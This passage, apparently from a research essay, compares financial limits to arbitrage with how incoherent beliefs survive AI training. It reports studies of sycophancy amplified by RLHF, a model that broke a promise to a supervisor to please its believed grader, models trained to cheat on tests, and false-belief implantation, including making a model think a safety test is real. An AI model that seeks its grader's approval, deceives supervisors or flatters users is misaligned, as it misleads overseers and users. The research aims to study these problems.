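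At funds with short notice periods, a bad year also predicted a return 3.9 percentage points lower the next year, while at funds with long notice periods it predicted a return 1.4 points higher. After good years, the notice period made no detectable difference. We would expect this pattern under Shleifer and Vishny's theory, because a fund doesn't need protection from withdrawals when investors aren't leaving.

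The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of protection, since funds choose their own rules. In Hombert and Thesmar's version of the model, funds choose stronger protection when their trades could lose more before recovering. Those trades can also rebound more, so some of the difference in returns may come from the trades rather than the protection. The study does show that most arbitrageurs have little time. On average, investors could withdraw a dollar after about three months.

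### Waiting for a question to resolve

Some mispricing takes much longer than three months to disappear. Shleifer and Vishny note that a portfolio of cheap shares beat the main US share index in only about 60% of one-year periods, but much more reliably over five years. A manager whose reputation depends on the next year or two has good reason to avoid such a trade, even a good one.

Prediction markets show the cost of waiting, because people there trade dollar tickets like those in the rain example, at prices that are roughly probabilities. In an example from Maresca's *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026), a ticket costs 50 cents and a trader believes the event has a 60% chance. The expected gain is 10 cents, whether the answer comes tomorrow or in five years. But 50 cents in a bond paying 4% a year would earn about 11 cents in five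 years, with much less risk. So the trader can know that the price is wrong and still have good reason not to buy the ticket.

On Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, traders could bet on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) reports that a "No" ticket cost around 96 cents for months. Someone certain that he would not return would pay roughly that much if the same money could earn 4% elsewhere, so the price doesn't necessarily mean that traders saw a 4% chance of the Second Coming.

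Gebele and Matthes looked for this effect across Polymarket. Among tickets priced at 90 cents or more, events happened more often than the prices implied, and the gap grew by about 3 percentage points for every 180 days left until payment. Adjusting for the cost of waiting removed 48% to 88% of that growth. The range is wide because they had to infer the cost from the prices of nearly certain tickets, and any remaining doubt about those events makes the cost look higher than it is.

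Part of what looks like mistaken belief in a market price is compensation to traders for waiting. A language model's credence includes no such compensation, so any error that short horizons leave in it is entirely mistaken belief.

Contradictions can also persist when traders have to wait for the payoff from exploiting them. Some Polymarket questions have several possible answers, exactly one of them correct, and traders can buy Yes and No tickets on each. If a full set of Yes tickets costs 97 cents, buying the set is a Dutch book, but the buyer can't collect the dollar until the question resolves. A full set of No tickets on n answers pays n − 1 dollars, and Polymarket lets traders exchange that set for cash immediately. Traders can also convert smaller sets of No tickets, but Polymarket offers no such exchange for Yes tickets.

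*Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) reports that, during sampled hours over five weeks, there were 2,098 episodes in which Yes tickets were too cheap to be consistent with the other prices, and only 36 in which No tickets were. In a separate record of past trades, 97% of the estimated arbitrage profit came from converting No tickets. Under an older Polymarket system that didn't allow these conversions, contradictions were about equally common on both sides. This is what the theory of limited capital predicts, but other things also changed between the two systems, so the comparison doesn't prove that the conversions made the difference.

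Trades that closely matched one of two specific ways of locking in a profit made about $1.1 million in total. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) had estimated $40 million, largely because it counted a much wider range of trades.

Contradictions between prices tend to be brief when bets pay out within hours. In *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026) followed prices for 173 basketball games and looked for contradictions, such as a higher price on a team winning by at least two points than on the same team winning at all. They found 290 episodes, and those during play lasted a median of 16 seconds. More than half of the episodes that Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes timed lasted at least 50 minutes. The two studies used different methods, so the comparison is only rough.

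Some contradictions weren't worth a trader's time even when the payout came quickly. In about three quarters of the basketball episodes, the number of tickets on offer limited the trade to an average of 15. At the typical return of about 1%, a trader would have made about 15 cents.

The best evidence that long horizons matter less than this suggests comes from Maresca's simulations, in which language models acted as traders. Moving the payment date from four days away to two years away cut the share of their wealth that they invested in the market from 75% to 17%, but added only about 0.7 percentage points of pricing error. Maresca contrasts this with an earlier study of real markets by Page and Clemen, which found errors of 4.7 to 10.9 points. Real long-dated questions are also harder to answer, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of delay from the effect of ignorance, whereas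 the simulated traders had the same information at both horizons. A few willing traders may be enough to keep a price nearly right, at least when all of them are well informed.

### Budgets and deadlines in training

For an AI model, capital corresponds to the share of error-correcting resources that reaches a particular error, such as training examples, an adversary's queries or reviewers' hours. As in finance, this share can be very small even when the total is large.

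Outsiders can also correct a model less easily than a market, where anyone with money can trade. An outsider who finds a contradiction in a company's chatbot can report or publish it, but only the company can retrain the model. If the company has released the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), outsiders can correct their own copies, but not anyone else's.

The horizon can take several forms. In reinforcement learning, the training score depends on how well the model does in each attempt at a task, called an episode. The score won't reflect any damage a false belief does after the episode ends. Nobody can score a forecast about 2035 against the outcome until 2035, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model. The end of training is also a horizon, since any remaining error stays in the model until somebody trains it again.

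Because of these delays, short horizons should protect inaccurate beliefs more than incoherent ones, provided that the developer checks for incoherence. A developer can check today whether a model's probabilities for rival outcomes in 2035 add up to 1, and can penalize the model if they don't. The check works somewhat like Polymarket's exchange for No tickets, which lets a trader profit from a contradiction before anyone knows the answer. If training scores forecasts only against outcomes, it can't correct contradictions about 2035 any sooner than other errors in those forecasts.

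### How long a rare error survives

A toy calculation illustrates how a small budget can leave an error almost untouched. The numbers are invented and don't describe any real model. Suppose that a share e of training steps touches a particular error, and that each touch removes a fraction k of what is left. After T steps, the share of the error remaining is approximately:

exp(−k·e·T)

A constant fraction is a reasonable assumption for a squared-error penalty, because gradient descent's corrections then shrink in proportion to the error. If k is 0.01 and training lasts a million steps, the results are:

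| Share of steps that touch the error (e) | Number of touches | Error remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 37% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.005% |

All three errors are equally easy to correct when they come up in training, and differ only in how often they come up. Removing 99% of the rarest would take about 46 million steps.

Contradictions could easily be rare in this sense, because each one involves at least two answers. Ten thousand claims form about 50 million pairs, so a million checks of one pair each would cover only 2%. Some contradictions appear only when three or more answers are compared, and there are far more combinations of that size.

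However, the calculation treats each error as separate, which is probably too pessimistic. Training a model on one contradictory pair may teach it something general about probabilities and correct thousands of similar pairs. In that case, e would have to include every step that helps indirectly and might be many times larger. The formula also leaves out the possibility that training on unrelated material could bring the error back. How far a correction spreads is an empirical question, and it matters more here than the total length of training.

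### Whether budgets follow recent success

The toy calculation assumes a small, fixed budget. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, the budget also shrinks as the error grows, because investors can withdraw their money. Ordinary training has no built-in equivalent. If one step of gradient descent makes an error worse, the next step still uses as many examples as before. Gradient descent also has no equivalent of the money that arbitrageurs hold in reserve for fear of a loss when a further fall is likely.

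In the arbitrage model, the price reaches V at date 3 even if every arbitrageur has left, so a trader with enough money and patience is sure to win. Nothing guarantees that a language model's credences will be correct by the end of training, so the outlook for AI is worse.

The people who fund and schedule training could still behave like investors. Suppose a team trains a model to give more consistent forecasts, and its first scores on a popular test are lower. Managers may struggle to tell whether the method is bad or just needs more time. A hedge fund's investors have much the same problem. If the managers cut the team's computing budget, the correction will weaken before it has had time to work. In the toy calculation, halving e midway through training would leave 47% of the middle error instead of 37%.

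The claim that AI companies allocate resources this way is a conjecture. Testing it would require records of how much computing power and staff time correction teams received after good and bad results. The effect could also be reversed for some teams. A team that attacks a model to find its faults looks successful when it finds many, so its budget may grow as the model gets worse. It would be more likely to lose funding when it finds very few, even though the remaining faults might be the rare ones that take longest to find.

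If budgets follow recent results, a developer could adopt the hedge funds' remedy and guarantee a team's resources for a fixed period. Shleifer and Vishny explain that few investors accept such terms because they risk being stuck with a bad manager for a long time. A developer would similarly risk being stuck with a bad method.

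## Feedback that punishes correct answers

A correction team with a guaranteed budget can still make a model worse if it relies on wrong feedback. Similarly, De Long and colleagues showed that market prices can stay wrong even if investors never withdraw their money from arbitrageurs. Arbitrageurs dislike risk and must eventually sell, so they limit their bets against wrong prices in case noise traders, who act on mistaken beliefs, make those prices worse.

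### A risk that traders create

In their model, people live for two periods. The young divide their money between two assets, which pay the same fixed dividend, r, each period. When they are old, they sell what they hold and spend the proceeds. Anyone can swap a unit of the safe asset for one unit of goods at any time, so its price is always 1. The risky asset exists in a fixed quantity, and the old can only sell it to the next generation. De Long and colleagues usually think of the safe asset as a short-term bond and the risky one as company shares.

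Because the dividends are identical, the share should also cost 1, and it would if everyone were well informed. But a fraction μ of each generation are noise traders, who misjudge the share's expected price next period by a random amount ρₜ. This amount has an average of ρ* and a variance of σ², and all the noise traders in a generation make the same mistake. The price of the share is then:

pₜ = 1 + μ(ρₜ − ρ*)/(1 + r) + μρ*/r − 2γμ²σ²/(r(1 + r)²)

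The 1 is the share's true value. The second term is positive when today's noise traders are more optimistic than usual and negative when they are less optimistic. The third reflects their usual optimism, which affects the price in every generation. The last term is a discount for risk, because whoever buys the share will have to sell it to a generation whose mood nobody can predict. The parameter γ measures how much traders dislike risk.

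If the noise traders are right on average, ρ* is zero and the third term disappears, but the discount remains. Informed traders know that the share is too cheap, and they buy an amount equal to their expected gain divided by 2γ times the variance of next period's price. For a given expected gain, doubling the variance therefore halves their purchases. The dividends are certain, so the noise traders' changing opinions are the only source of the risk that keeps informed traders from correcting the price.

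A trader who never had to sell could ignore that risk. If the share cost 85 cents and the bond a dollar, the trader could borrow a bond, sell it, buy the share and keep 15 cents. The share's dividends would always cover those owed on the bond. For a trader who does have to sell, the risk matters most when the noise traders' moods last about as long as that trader can wait, or longer.

### How mistaken traders can earn more

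Friedman expected mistaken traders to lose money and leave the market. In this model, the average return of a noise trader minus that of an informed trader is:

ρ* − (1 + r)²(ρ*² + σ²)/(2γμσ²)

Holding more of the share raises optimistic noise traders' returns, because the share pays extra for its risk. Two effects lower their returns. Their optimism raises the price they pay (the ρ*² in the formula), and they buy most when other noise traders are also buying and the price is high (the σ² beside it). Both effects shrink when the market is risky enough to make informed traders cautious, which is why risk appears in the denominator.

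In this invented example, a share's true value is a dollar, the dividend is 10%, half of all traders are noise traders, and their opinion has a standard deviation of 2 cents. Traders dislike risk enough (γ is about 151) to make the discount 25 cents.

| Noise traders' average optimism | Average price | Noise traders' extra return per period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cents | 75 cents | −0.8 cents |
| 1 cent | 80 cents | 0 |
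| 2 cents | 85 cents | +0.4 cents |
| 4 cents | 95 cents | 0 |
| 5 cents | 100 cents | −0.8 cents |

Moderate optimism pays here only because the traders are extremely averse to risk. By the formula, optimism can pay only if γμσ is greater than (1 + r)², which here requires γ to be above 121. Uncertainty about dividends would make it easier for noise traders to earn more than informed traders, since it gives informed traders another reason to trade cautiously. Even when noise traders earn more on average, they take on so much risk that they would have been better off with the informed traders' strategy. Their high average could also come from a few very lucky traders, while most end up poor.

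De Long and colleagues also consider new traders who copy whichever strategy has recently earned more. When noise traders' average optimism is 2 cents, they tend to take over if they start as more than 40% of traders and dwindle if they start as less. If the new traders took risk into account, noise traders would dwindle from any starting point. AI developers also copy training methods that have scored well, so if a flawed grader produces the scores, methods that suit the grader could spread similarly.

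### One business, two share prices

For most of the twentieth century, Royal Dutch, a Dutch company, and Shell, a British one, jointly owned a single oil business. They split its profits 60 to 40, so Royal Dutch as a whole should have been worth 1.5 times as much as Shell, but the ratio was often far from 1.5. Gromb and Vayanos list "Siamese-twin" shares like these among the price differences that are especially hard to explain with standard theory. Tax differences between investors in the two countries might justify some gap, but both companies' dividends came from the same profits.

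A trader could buy the cheaper company's shares and bet against the other's, but the price gap might widen before the trader had to sell. 3Com had promised to hand over its Palm shares by the end of the year. Royal Dutch and Shell had set no date for exchanging one company's shares for the other's, so a trader might have had to wait indefinitely.

Closed-end funds provide more direct evidence that a set date for cashing out matters. These funds own a portfolio of shares, and investors trade shares in the fund itself, often for less than the portfolio is worth. De Long and colleagues cite evidence that this discount shrinks considerably once a fund announces that it will let investors cash out at the portfolio's value. Their theory predicts this, because after the announcement traders no longer depend on the mood of the next buyer. The theory also requires the discounts on different funds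 to move together, which they seem to do.

### Random errors and biased graders

In AI training, misleading feedback comes from wrong labels, biased raters and faulty reward models (models trained to predict people's ratings and then used in place of those ratings). Its effect depends on whether the errors are random or systematic.

Suppose a grader compares a coherent answer with an incoherent one and prefers the incoherent one with probability p. If each correct verdict pushes the model one unit toward coherence and each wrong verdict pushes it one unit away, the average push toward coherence is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. When p is 0.4, this is 0.2, a fifth of what a perfect grader would give.

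The two answers also differ in length, tone and much else, so each comparison adds random fluctuations unrelated to coherence. Over n comparisons, the total push toward coherence grows in proportion to n, but the fluctuations grow only in proportion to √n. The number of comparisons needed for the push to exceed the fluctuations is therefore roughly proportional to 1/(1 − 2p)², where p is the grader's error rate. When p is 0.4, that means 25 times as many comparisons as with a perfect grader.

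For example, suppose the fluctuation in a single comparison is ten times the size of a perfect grader's push, and the total push has to be twice the total fluctuation:

| Chance that the grader prefers the incoherent answer (p) | Average push toward coherence | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 400 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | about 1,100 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | about 10,000 |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | about 1,000,000 |
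| 0.5 | 0 | no number is enough |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | about 10,000, to teach the contradiction |

A grader that prefers the incoherent answer more than half the time teaches the model to contradict itself, and more training makes this worse. Below that rate, the grader's errors only slow the correction down. The change at 50% can be very sharp. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes networks trained with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, which move toward always taking whichever action earns a reward more often. With enough training, such a network would become coherent almost always if the grader preferred the incoherent answer 49% of the time, and incoherent almost always if it did so 51% of the time.

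The relevant value of p is the one for the kind of question being graded, because a grader that is right 95% of the time overall might still be wrong most of the time about unlikely events if it gives confident answers higher scores.

Random errors affect models and markets differently. Noise traders who are right on average still keep the share cheap, because informed traders buy less when the price is volatile. Gradient descent doesn't avoid risk in this way. Some common versions take smaller steps when the feedback is noisy, but small steps in the right direction still add up. Random errors therefore block a correction only if training ends too soon. If the grader above has a p of 0.4 and training stops after 2,000 comparisons, the total push has about a 19% chance of favoring the contradiction. A systematic bias can block the correction however long training lasts.

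Similar averaging happens in markets. According to De Long and colleagues, if noise traders made unrelated mistakes about many small assets, informed traders could spread their money across all of them and remove the mispricing. The risk in their model arises when noise traders make the same mistake at the same time.

Reward models can turn random errors in ratings into systematic ones. Suppose a reward model learns about one kind of question from nine ratings, each with a 40% chance of favoring the incoherent answer. The chance that at least five of the nine favor it is 27%. If the reward model follows the majority, it will then favor the incoherent answer every time that kind of question comes up. Collecting more ratings would make this error less likely, but more training against the same reward model would not correct it.

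### Raters who prefer agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what a user seems to believe, even when the user is wrong. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of existing preference data, which found that people are more likely to prefer responses that match the user's views. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

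*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how training can amplify this preference. A reward model gives each answer a score, r, based on which answers people preferred. Training then favors high-scoring answers while penalizing the model for moving too far from its original behavior. Ideally, this multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr), where β measures how hard training pushes for a high score, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A trait therefore becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with e^(βr) among the original model's answers.

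Suppose that before training, a model agrees with a false belief in 30% of its answers, and raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction 55% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores, agreeing answers score ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, higher than corrections. If β is 10, training multiplies the odds of agreement by (0.55/0.45)¹⁰, or about 7.4, and the model ends up agreeing 76% of the time. If raters instead preferred the agreeing answer 45% of the time, agreement would fall to about 5%.

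These invented numbers assume that all agreeing answers get the same score and that all corrections do too. When scores vary, training can increase sycophancy even if the grader favors corrections on average. Shapira and colleagues show that this can happen when a few agreeing answers get extremely high scores and training pushes hard enough. But if the original model almost never agrees with a false belief, training has little to amplify. In their experiments, reward models often favored agreement on some questions, and the model's behavior shifted in every setup they tried. They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing sycophancy.

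Sycophancy can produce contradictions that no single rater notices. Suppose two users ask about a fair coin that has just landed heads five times in a row. One is sure that tails is due, and the other believes in lucky streaks. A sycophantic model tells the first that tails has a 70% chance and the second that heads does. Both users rate it highly, so the feedback rewards both answers. But the two probabilities add up to 1.4, so a trader can sell the model half of a $1 ticket on each outcome, collect 70 cents and pay out 50. The arbitrage profit is 0.2 per unit staked, twice the profit in the rain example.

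### Models that learn what the grader rewards

Unlike a market price, which can't anticipate the traders who correct it, a model can learn to predict its grader. De Long and colleagues suggest that informed traders with short horizons may do something similar by guessing what the crowd will do next instead of betting against it. If a model is scored at the end of each task, predicting the grader can be the most reliable way to score well.

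This behavior, known as reward-seeking, is hard to detect when the grader rewards what the developer wants, because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one then act alike. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, told the two apart by changing what models believed about their grader. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and another copy on documents in which these preferences were swapped. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

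They ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

The researchers also tested harmless choices of programming style. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leadership. The results changed relatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other. This suggests that training made the model more sensitive to its grader specifically, rather than to anything it read. The researchers then tested versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that others had trained to cheat on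 tests. These versions shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3 and didn't find it. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. It differs from the model in the original study in many ways, including its training, so it isn't clear which difference explains the different results. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to coding tasks like the ones they tested.

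*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) provides some evidence about why training might encourage reward-seeking. It tested a prediction from the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology in which a trait spreads if it is correlated with reproductive success. In training, reward takes the place of reproductive success. The experiment rewarded only correct answers and tracked 15 patterns of activity inside a model. Patterns that were positively correlated with reward at the start generally became stronger, and those that were negatively correlated generally became weaker, although most of the change happened in about the first five of the 20 training steps. A habit of thinking about the grader could spread in the same way if it tends to accompany high scores.

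*Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes an AI more likely to develop a habit of working out what the grader wants. That habit may help on every task, while a trick that works on one task gets reinforced only on that task and similar ones. The argument assumes that the habit improves scores on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. One reader objected that the mathematical model leaves out the effort of thinking about the grader. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test arguments like this one.

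If reward-seeking extends to probabilities, a model might avoid contradictions only where it expects someone to check for them. The checks themselves would not reveal this. Researchers could look for it by adapting Højmark and colleagues' method. They would teach one copy of a model that its grader checks whether probabilities add up, teach another that its grader ignores this, and compare the arbitrage profit available from each copy's answers.

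## Correctors that do not act together

Correctors may leave an error in place even when they have enough money, time and accurate feedback. If it takes many of them to correct a price, and none knows when the others will act, each may do best by waiting. Economists call this synchronization risk. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) models it with traders who don't mind risk, never have to sell, and together have enough money to correct the price. The model therefore excludes the obstacles that Shleifer and Vishny, and De Long and colleagues, described.

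### When to leave a bubble

In the model, the price of a share grows at a rate g, which is higher than the interest rate r. Good news justifies this growth until a random date t₀. After that, overexcited investors keep pushing the price up at the same rate, so a growing part of it is a bubble. Informed traders discover the bubble one after another over a period of length η, and none of them knows how many found out earlier. Once a fraction κ of them have sold, the price immediately falls to its proper level, and anyone who still holds the share takes the loss.

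A trader who knows about the bubble compares two amounts. Let p be the price, β the fraction of it that is bubble, and h the chance of a crash per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Over a short time Δ, holding the share risks an expected loss of hΔ × βp. Selling it gives up a gain of about (g − r)Δ × p, the amount by which the share would outgrow savings. The trader should therefore sell as soon as:

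h × β ≥ g − r

For example, if half of a share's price is bubble and the price grows 40% a year faster than savings, it pays to keep the share until the chance of a crash reaches about 7% a month.

That chance depends on what the other traders do. Suppose each of them waits for a time τ after finding out. It takes ηκ for a fraction κ to find out, so the crash comes at t₀ + ηκ + τ. A trader whose own wait has just ended, and who sees the price still rising, can infer that at most a fraction κ found out earlier. The crash must then come within the next ηκ. If t₀ was equally likely to be any date, the chance of a crash per unit of time is 1/(ηκ) at that moment. Putting this into the selling rule gives the size of the bubble when it bursts:

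β = (g − r) × ηκ

Abreu and Brunnermeier use (1 − e^(−ληκ))/λ instead of ηκ because they assume that the bubble starts with a constant probability λ per unit of time. The two expressions are nearly equal when λ is small.

In the invented example below, the share's price outgrows savings by 40% a year, its proper value grows at the interest rate after t₀, and the price falls once half the informed traders have sold.

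| Time until all traders know (η) | Time until half know | Each trader's wait | Time until the crash | Part of the price that is bubble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 months | 3 weeks | 6.7 months | 20% |
| 2 years | 12 months | 3.3 months | 15.3 months | 40% |
| 3 years | 18 months | 9.5 months | 27.5 months | 60% |
| 4 years | 24 months | 24.3 months | 48.3 months | 80% |

In the last row, the crash comes just after the last informed trader learns that the price is wrong. At that point, half of the informed traders still hold the share.

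Traders cannot conclude that the bubble will never start by reasoning backward from the latest date it could last. The reasoning would be that nobody will hold the share on the final day, so nobody will hold it the day before, and so on back to the start, but each step requires traders to know what the others know. By t₀ + η everyone knows about the bubble, but the last trader to find out cannot rule out having been the first. It takes until t₀ + 2η for everyone to know that everyone knows, and each further level of knowledge takes another η.

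Abreu and Brunnermeier's *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage* (2002) found a similar delay when the mispricing doesn't grow. Traders in its model pay a running cost, c, such as a fee for borrowing shares, to bet against a wrong price, so they wait until h × β reaches c. They wait longer if the cost is higher, if the mispricing is smaller, or if it takes longer for all of them to find out about it. Small errors therefore last longest, as they tend to in a model trained on squared error, though for a different reason.

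### News that ends the delay

A public event can end the delay because many traders see it at the same moment. In the 2003 model, the event doesn't have to contain any information about the share. Suppose every trader who has known about the bubble for long enough sells when the event occurs. If they make up at least a fraction κ of the traders, the price falls. If there are too few of them, they learn that the bubble started later than they had feared, so they buy the share back and the bubble lasts a while longer.

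An event that everyone foresees doesn't have this effect. If all traders planned to sell on a particular Friday, each would want to sell on Thursday. Brunnermeier notes in lecture slides that a surprise event avoids this problem. A trader could also try to end the delay by announcing that the price is wrong, but others might suspect the trader of trying to move the price for profit.

Hedge funds invested heavily in technology shares during the bubble that peaked in March 2000. *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004) used the quarterly filings of 53 hedge fund managers to track their holdings of the Nasdaq shares that were most expensive relative to company sales. At the peak, these shares made up 31% of the funds' US share portfolios, compared with 21% of the market. The filings leave out bets against shares, but the funds' returns suggest these bets did not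 offset their technology holdings.

The funds probably knew that prices were too high. They tended to reduce their holdings of individual technology shares before those shares fell, and a portfolio that copied their technology holdings beat similar shares by about 4.5% a quarter. They had no such advantage in other sectors. Timing was still difficult. Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed George Soros's Quantum Fund, explained its late exit by saying, "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth." Tiger Management, which had largely avoided technology shares, closed before the bubble burst.

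This evidence fits synchronization risk, but it also fits other explanations. Tiger's closure is consistent with Shleifer and Vishny's account of impatient investors, and informed traders might have bought technology shares to sell them later to trend followers, as another theory predicts. Brunnermeier and Nagel describe their work as closer to a case study than a formal test, and the funds owned only about 0.3% of all US shares. However, data on larger investors show a similar pattern. According to *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011), institutions bought more of the new supply of technology shares than individuals did until March 2000, then sold broadly while individuals bought faster.

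### Too many corrections

Traders who can't see one another may also correct a price too much. Jeremy Stein described this problem, known as crowding, in *Sophisticated Investors and Market Efficiency* (2009). Suppose a share is 10 cents too cheap, each trader's purchase raises its price by 1 cent, and each trader expects nine others to buy. If twenty buy, the share ends up 10 cents too expensive. Traders who know the share's proper value can stop buying when the price reaches it. The danger is greater with strategies that don't involve an estimate of value, such as buying whatever has recently risen.

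Teams that correct an AI model without consulting each other could overcorrect it. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. One team might lower the first number to 0.4 while another lowers the second to 0.4. Either change alone would make the probabilities coherent, but after both they add up to 0.8. A trader betting against the model is guaranteed a profit of 0.1 per unit staked, the same as before the changes.

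### Changing one belief at a time

More often, a correction requires several changes and only one is made. Suppose a company has moved its head office from Paris to Rome, but a model still assigns only a 10% probability to the office being in Rome and 10% to it being in Italy. These probabilities are out of date but coherent. If a developer raises only the probability of Rome, to 90%, the model becomes more accurate about the city but now assigns Rome a much higher probability than Italy. The arbitrage profit rises from 0 to 0.4.

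Berglund and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained models on invented statements of the form "A is B" and found that the models couldn't answer questions that required "B is A". GPT-4 had a similar weakness with real people. It was right 79% of the time when asked to name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, but only 33% of the time when given the parent's name and asked for the celebrity.

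Other researchers tried changing a model's stored facts directly. ROME, for example, finds the weights that store a particular fact and changes them. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such methods worked well on the edited fact but averaged below 50% on tests of related facts, though larger models did better.

AlphaEdit is a newer method that tries to shield other knowledge while it changes a fact. *SUIT* (2025) tested it on 100 edits about well-known subjects. To see what the tests measure, imagine editing a model so that Anna's brother is Ben:

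| Kind of question | Example | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same fact, with another name for the subject | Who is the brother of Annie (Anna's nickname)? | 100% |
| Fact about the new answer | Where was Anna's brother born? | 48% |
| Logical consequence | Who is Ben's sister? | 21% |
| Same fact, reached through a description | Who is the brother of the woman who wrote a certain book (Anna's)? | 0% |

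These figures may overstate the models' performance. The tests come from a collection called RippleEdits, and *PropMEND* (2025) found that in its own test set from that collection, the edit contained the answer to 31.9% of the questions about related facts, so a model could answer those by copying.

Edits can also change facts that should have stayed the same. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five editing methods on GPT-J, a fairly old open model. On average, 63% of the related facts that should have changed did, but 65% of those that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. This damage was more common where the facts to preserve were stored close together.

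Huang and colleagues then planned the changes to linked facts together before altering any weights, and canceled edits whose plans looked unlikely to work. This improved the measures of both spread and preservation by at least 7%. The result supports the idea that some corrections work better when made together, although planning them also requires working out which facts are linked.

### Training on many consistent documents

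A developer can also train a model on thousands of artificial documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that all treat a claim as true. Researchers call this synthetic document fine-tuning and often use it to implant false beliefs, for example to make a model think that a safety test is real. These experiments are still informative about corrections because they show how far a change in one belief spreads to others.

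In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this training with AlphaEdit on Llama 3.3 70B. One of the false claims they tried to implant was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. AlphaEdit often changed one aspect of a belief without making the whole belief consistent, and editing more versions of each claim didn't reliably help. Models trained on 40,000 documents, by contrast, usually applied the claim to related tasks, such as writing code for an oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, and tended to defend it when another model pointed out contradictions. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, giving the model more time to reason had almost no effect on the implanted beliefs.

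With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, using more kinds barely affected answers to direct questions but greatly improved the spread to indirect ones. Making the documents more consistent with one another helped much more than making them realistic. The documents act a little like a public event in the bubble model, since they push many related answers in the same direction at the same time.

The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. One model learned in training that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. It used the false law to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticize a text that stated the law, it identified the error. Correcting a false belief may be easier than implanting one, because the rest of what the model has learned should support the correction, but these experiments didn't test that.

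A belief can also spread through a model's answers without having the effect its developers want. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used about 56,000 documents describing a world in which AI systems that cheat on their training tasks help safety research. The documents were meant to keep a model that learned to cheat from misbehaving more widely, but they didn't prevent the wider misbehavior.

Training on documents can also damage unrelated beliefs. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, used the method to give Qwen3-14B unusual habits, such as promoting itself. After this training, the probability the model gave to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%. Its preferences also became less decisive, falling from 65 to 33 on a scale where 0 means choosing at random and 100 means always making the same choice.

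The damage was smaller when the researchers trained the change into an earlier version of the model, one that had not yet learned to act as an assistant, and then added the resulting weight changes to the finished model. Harry Potter's chance of being real was then 25%, and decisiveness was 45. So a patch made separately is not always worse than one made on the finished model. Here, training the finished model directly seems to have disturbed more of what it had already learned.

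Models can also get better at spreading a change. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by a short statement of the fact. They then gave it new facts in the same format. On simple questions, the model acted on a new fact without attributing it to the prompt 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after 10,000.

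On some questions about indirect consequences, this model came close to models trained separately on each fact, but it gave up the belief more easily when users pushed back. Still, the result suggests a correction can spread much further than the toy calculation about rare errors allowed, at least in models that have practiced drawing out implications.

### Inside and outside a training run

The comparison with traders does not hold within a single training run. A trader can gain by waiting for others to move first, whereas gradient descent adjusts all the trainable weights at each step. But this doesn't guarantee that all the related answers change. The models in the reversal experiments also learned through gradient descent, and nothing in their training data rewarded them for answering in the other direction.

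Two teams can still each have a reason to wait for the other to act first. Suppose a model's probabilities are 0.2 too high, and the developers of a weather app have learned to subtract 0.2 from them. If the model's team corrects the error first, the app's forecasts become too low. If the app's team stops subtracting first, they become too high. A manager can avoid both errors by announcing one date for both changes, because neither team gains by acting a day early, as a trader would.

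Separate patches are also slow when penalties conflict. Suppose a model gives probability 0 to two claims that are both true and always go together. Its penalty is the squared error on each answer plus three times the squared difference between the answers:

penalty = (1 − x)² + (1 − y)² + 3(x − y)²

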